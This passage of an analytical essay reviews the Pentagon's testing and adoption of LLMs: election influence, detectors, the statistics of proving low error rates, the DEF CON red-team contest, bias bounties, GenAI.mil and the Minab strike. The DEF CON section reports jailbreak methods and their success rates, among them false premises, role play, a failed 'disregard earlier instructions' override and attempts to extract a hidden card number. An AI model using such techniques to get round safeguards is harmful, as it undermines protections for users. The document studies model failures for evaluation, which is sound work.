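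An Iranian case from October 2026 comes closest to what Martell feared. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an attempt to place almost 100 fabricated stories by seven imaginary reporters in small and medium-sized news outlets. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said the copy seemed authentic enough that legitimate outlets were publishing it. Fluent writing helped solve the distribution problem by getting the stories past editors whose readers already trusted them. It is unknown how many of those readers believed the stories.

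In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, much of the visible AI content came from American political advertisers. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. One ad showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. Advertisers adopted AI quickly, but these figures don't measure whether the ads changed any votes, and an AI-generated ad isn't necessarily deceptive.

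Foreign operations were also getting cheaper while defences weakened. DiMolfetta (2026) reported declining cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026) wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* that fundamental questions remained about AI's reliability and effectiveness. It may be too early for good measurements of the midterms.

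There are good reasons to doubt that the experimental effects carry over to elections. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, paid volunteers talked with the AI for a median of 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a propagandist's chatbot. The operations that OpenAI exposed mostly produced articles and posts rather than conversations, which the 2025 experiments had found to be 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. People also have other sources of information, and most of the effect fades within months.

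But the lack of a proven effect isn't strong evidence of safety, since a successful covert operation would be hard to find and its effect on votes even harder to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Even a lasting shift of 1.9 points could matter in a close race if such conversations reached enough voters. Martell seems to have been right that LLMs can persuade people of falsehoods, but damage to elections remains unproven.

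### Detectors, watermarks and labels

Chatbots are poor at the kind of detection Martell wanted from vendors. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. The chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Specialists also struggle, and the Wesleyan Media Project called its count of AI ads almost certainly too low because AI use is so hard to detect.

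Even a very good detector produces many false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a detector classifies 99 percent of articles correctly, whether a person or an AI wrote them. If an editor runs it on 1,000 submissions, 10 of them written by an AI, it will flag about 10 of those and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so people will have written about half of the articles it flags.

Watermarks avoid some of this guesswork. In a typical text watermark, the model chooses certain words slightly more often, in a pattern its developer can later test for. But heavy rewriting can remove the pattern, and someone running an open model can leave the watermark out. A watermark can therefore help show that a text came from a particular company's model, but the lack of one doesn't show that a person wrote it.

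Labelling rules depend on advertisers and platforms to disclose their use of AI, and Xinhua reports that much of the AI content in the midterms carried no disclosure. Even when labels are present, they may not protect people much. Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated had not reduced their persuasive effect. Readers may reasonably want to know where a message came from, but they can't judge from a label whether to believe it.

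In these cases, detection worked best when AI companies monitored their own users. OpenAI can see what its users ask ChatGPT to write and can connect accounts that behave alike, while an editor sees only the finished article. This method can expose a whole operation, but it works only if the company chooses to look, and it covers only that company's products. The people behind Stop News, for example, made some of their videos with other companies' AI tools.

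## Testing how models fail, and what the Pentagon did next

Martell appealed to the hackers at DEF CON as the first step of a plan. Their findings would lead to acceptability conditions, which would give buyers something definite to demand from industry. Hackers did much of what he asked, and the Pentagon kept testing after he left. It has since given LLMs to most of its workforce, but it is much less clear whether anyone has set the conditions.

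VentureBeat reports that Martell wanted the conditions to come with measurements of a model's accuracy and how often it hallucinates. The Decoder adds that he compared the conditions to the standards for self-driving cars. A usable condition has to state which questions the model will get, what counts as a wrong answer and how many wrong answers are acceptable. A vendor would find it harder to bluff about a limit of one wrong answer in 100,000 on the wiring of a particular radio than about selling "reliable AI".

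How many errors are acceptable depends on how much harm an error would do and whether anyone is likely to catch it. Someone who wants the gist of a German document can accept frequent errors and ask a human translator about the important passages. A soldier who connects the wrong widgets may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

Martell gave a more everyday example in his November 2023 interview with the Associated Press, carried in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A*. He trusted his car's adaptive cruise control but didn't use its lane-keeping because he thought it was terrible. He called this "justified confidence", which means knowing when a system works and when it might not.

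### How much testing five nines takes

If soldiers ask a model 10,000 questions a day and it is 99 percent accurate, it gives 100 wrong answers a day. At 99.999 percent, it gives one every ten days on average. If any one of those wrong answers could kill someone, even 99.999 percent isn't enough without another safeguard.

It is also hard to show that a model meets the standard. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it answers n independent questions without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs enough questions that a model with exactly that rate would get through them all no more than 5 percent of the time:

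0.99999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99999 ≈ 300,000

Showing 99 percent correctness takes only 299 questions. A single error in the five-nines test raises the requirement to about 474,000. Even a model that errs only once in a million answers would have about a 26 percent chance of making a mistake in the 300,000-question test. An expert who took a minute to mark each answer would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years.

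A weekend of hacking can't establish that a model rarely fails in ordinary use. The contest at DEF CON 31 produced over 17,000 conversations across eight models, or roughly 2,100 each. Even if all of a model's conversations had been ordinary questions answered correctly, they would have shown only that its error rate was below about 1 in 700. Hackers also look for the questions most likely to go wrong, so their success rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. Hacking is more useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for.

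Open-ended questions make errors even harder to measure. Two experts may disagree about whether an answer that omits a safety warning is wrong. If markers mistakenly fail one good answer in 1,000, a perfect model would get about 300 bad marks in 300,000 answers, while a model that just meets the five-nines limit should make only three real errors. Rewording the same question a hundred times doesn't give a hundred independent trials, and a new version of the model needs a new test. Five nines is probably a realistic requirement only for narrow tasks that a program can mark, such as finding the right page of a manual.

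### The contest at DEF CON

The contest, the Generative Red Team Challenge, took place in the convention's AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. The White House science office supported the contest. Each of the 2,244 participants had 50 minutes and could choose from 21 tasks, on problems ranging from false claims and bias to leaks of private information. They scored points for each success. The models did not carry company names, and according to Kasten, the organisers had deliberately weakened some for teaching purposes.

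The organisers published their results in April 2024. The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) gives these success rates:

| What contestants tried to get from the model | Submitted attempts that judges accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty mathematics | 76% |
| False geography | 61% |
| A hidden credit card number, or administrator access to a fictitious firm's network | More than half |
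| False legal information | 45% |
| Overcorrection for bias | 40% |
| A claim that one group of people is worth less than another | 24% |
| Excuses for human rights violations | 20% |

Contestants made only 2,702 submissions from the 17,000 conversations, presumably choosing the ones they thought had worked, so the 76 percent doesn't mean that the models got three-quarters of their sums wrong. The contest also tested 2023 models, and the mathematics figure in particular is a poor guide to today's.

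The most useful finding for Martell was that contestants misled the models more successfully with ordinary mistakes than with tricks. Telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts, but starting from a false premise worked much better. One contestant asked about the economic effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, and the chatbot wrote about the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. A soldier who wrongly assumes that two parts fit together could unintentionally mislead a model in the same way.

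The organisers similarly warn, in a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), that innocent users may steer a model towards the answer they want to hear, and that someone who sounds authoritative can get it to agree with a false claim. The summary also lists role play among the successful strategies, although the Post reports that familiar role-play tricks mostly failed. Requests for stories or characters may have worked where the well-known tricks didn't.

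The organisers acknowledged that the format made the results hard to analyse. The published conversations don't identify the vendors. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete products with extra filters. A buyer therefore couldn't use the results to choose between companies.

Sven Cattell, who helped run the contest, later criticized it. In a talk summary published by the security newsletter tl;dr sec, he called the event "misnamed" because red teaming requires an adversary and much of what now goes by that name has none. In DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack*, a report by the convention and the University of Chicago, he argued that public red teaming of a model isn't possible while the documents describing what it is supposed to do are fragmented and inadequate. He wanted developers to start with the uses and restrictions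 they intend, and each flaw report to include statistical evidence that the flaw matters in an intended use.

Cattell's order is more practical than Martell's, because a tester can't tell whether a chatbot's rough translation is a failure without knowing what the translation is for. But hackers may find dangers that make a buyer tighten the conditions, so setting conditions and testing have to alternate.

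The 2024 contest was closer to what Cattell wanted. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, while a panel from OLMo's safety program judged whether their reports called for changes to the model's documentation. The village paid $7,850 to 48 people, and the top earner had never heard of model evaluation before the event. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, found the contest "less flashy and more procedural" than the previous year's.

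### The Pentagon's own public tests

The CDAO started paying outsiders to find bias in LLMs while Martell still led it. Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024) reports that the first exercise ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024 and began with open-source chatbots. Contestants invented plausible military tasks and reported answers that favoured or discriminated against legally protected groups.

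The winner, writing as securingdev, described the results in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The model discriminated against pregnant women, regularly preferred contract proposals from companies led by men with traditionally English names, and favoured young men for medical research even when told to choose a diverse group. In one test, it picked the same three of five people ten times in a row. That alone doesn't prove bias, since a model that always chose the best-qualified people would do the same. But the winner varied one detail while holding the others constant, which is the right way to distinguish bias from selection on merit.

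Judging was the weak point, as the organisers had no clear guidelines for deciding what was biased. They rejected some findings because the model had used words such as "might" or "likely". The winner was also told, without explanation, that the client saw no bias in certain answers. Much as Cattell had feared, hackers found failures before anyone had clearly defined what counted as one.

A later exercise tested more clearly defined uses. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) reports that more than 200 clinicians and health analysts used fictional patients to test three LLMs on summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice. They found over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases, including demographic bias. The CDAO didn't name the models or say how many conversations the 800 came from, so outsiders can't calculate an error rate. But it planned to turn the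 findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors. This is very close to Martell's plan, though it lacks a published pass mark.

### Task Force Lima

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima inside the CDAO in August 2023 to study generative AI. Martell told the Associated Press that November that the task force was examining more than 160 possible uses. He stressed that he wasn't setting policy, but guessed that low-risk uses might be first drafts of writing or computer code, and perhaps finding information where someone can check the facts.

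In each case, a check can catch the model's error before it causes harm. A person edits the draft, and a compiler, the program that turns code into runnable software, rejects badly formed code. But a compiler will accept well-formed code that does the wrong thing, and the experiments on overreliance suggest that many editors will miss a mistake stated confidently.

The task force reported in December 2024, after Martell had left. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024) lists hallucinations, unexplainable answers, security weaknesses and limited test methods as obstacles to using generative AI. It tells leaders to deploy the technology only where it is well suited, but gives no numerical error limit for any use. It also identifies problems such as a shortage of computing power and purchasing rules designed for hardware.

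Its main advice was to keep running pilots with embedded test teams, but to close the task force. Martell's successor, Radha Plumb, announced a replacement, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, on 11 December. AFCEA reports that the cell started with $100 million. Federal News Network's *DoD sunsets Task Force Lima, introduces AI rapid capabilities cell* reports that Plumb said Lima had made enough progress to move on to "actual execution".

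### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon began its large rollout of LLMs in December 2025 with GenAI.mil, which gives military and civilian staff access to commercial models. Google's Gemini was available first. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that OpenAI's ChatGPT joined on 31 August 2026 for unclassified work, after months of security testing. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, joined at the same time.

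The Pentagon went from 80,000 AI users in December 2025 to 1.5 million by June, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Fortune (2026) put the figure at 1.7 million by the end of August, out of a workforce of about 3 million. On 24 September, Graham (2026) reported that GenAI.mil had seen more than 2 million users in one week. By April, staff had also used the platform to build 100,000 of their own agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence (DefenseScoop, 2026).

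User counts don't measure accuracy, and security testing mainly checks whether a system protects its data and resists attack. Fortune wrote in June that it was not yet known whether the work was any good. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has set an accuracy standard for GenAI.mil. If 2 million people each asked one question a week, a model that was right 99.9 percent of the time would give 2,000 wrong answers a week, compared with 20 at five nines. Most would probably be harmless mistakes in routine paperwork, but people can use a general-purpose chatbot for other work too.

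There is a good case for moving quickly. Task Force Lima warned that employees who lack a secure tool may type sensitive information into a public one, and it thought people learn the models' limits by using them. In September, the Pentagon's AI chief rejected calls for a slowdown, saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". OpenAI, an interested party, made its own case for military access in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026).

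*Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that Pentagon policy still has critical gaps and should move beyond vendor-led tests. It recommends standard safety thresholds in procurement, red teaming before deployment and benchmarking throughout a model's life. These proposals would still allow fast adoption for tasks like drafting emails. They would slow adoption mainly where errors are dangerous, as Martell wanted.

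### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a US strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's figure of 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir that reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time.

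Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, US officials blamed human error and thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, according to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by the Oman Observer. The report said Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

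In July, three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Over-reliance on AI became prominent in September, when Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarizes its findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one of several contributing causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The Pentagon had still not published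 its inquiry as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

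Even if Petraeus is right, AI could still have contributed, because a person who approves a recommendation without rechecking the data adds little protection. Bloomberg's account is the fullest and draws on people close to the inquiry, but most of the evidence still comes from anonymous sources. None of it shows that an LLM hallucinated a target. If the reports are accurate, Minab supports Martell's worry about misplaced trust much more than his worry about fluent falsehoods, because even a perfectly logical system would have gone wrong if it had relied on the old intelligence.

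### Models that hack

Martell asked hackers to attack LLMs, and the reports of his talk don't mention the danger that LLMs would themselves become capable attackers. Some sign of that danger appeared at DEF CON a year later, when teams in a Pentagon-sponsored contest used AI to find 22 planted software flaws. One team's system also found a real flaw in SQLite3, a widely used database program, that years of audits had missed. The contest was meant to help defenders, and the systems wrote fixes for 15 of the planted flaws, according to DEF CON Franklin. But attackers could use the same kind of system to find flaws to exploit.
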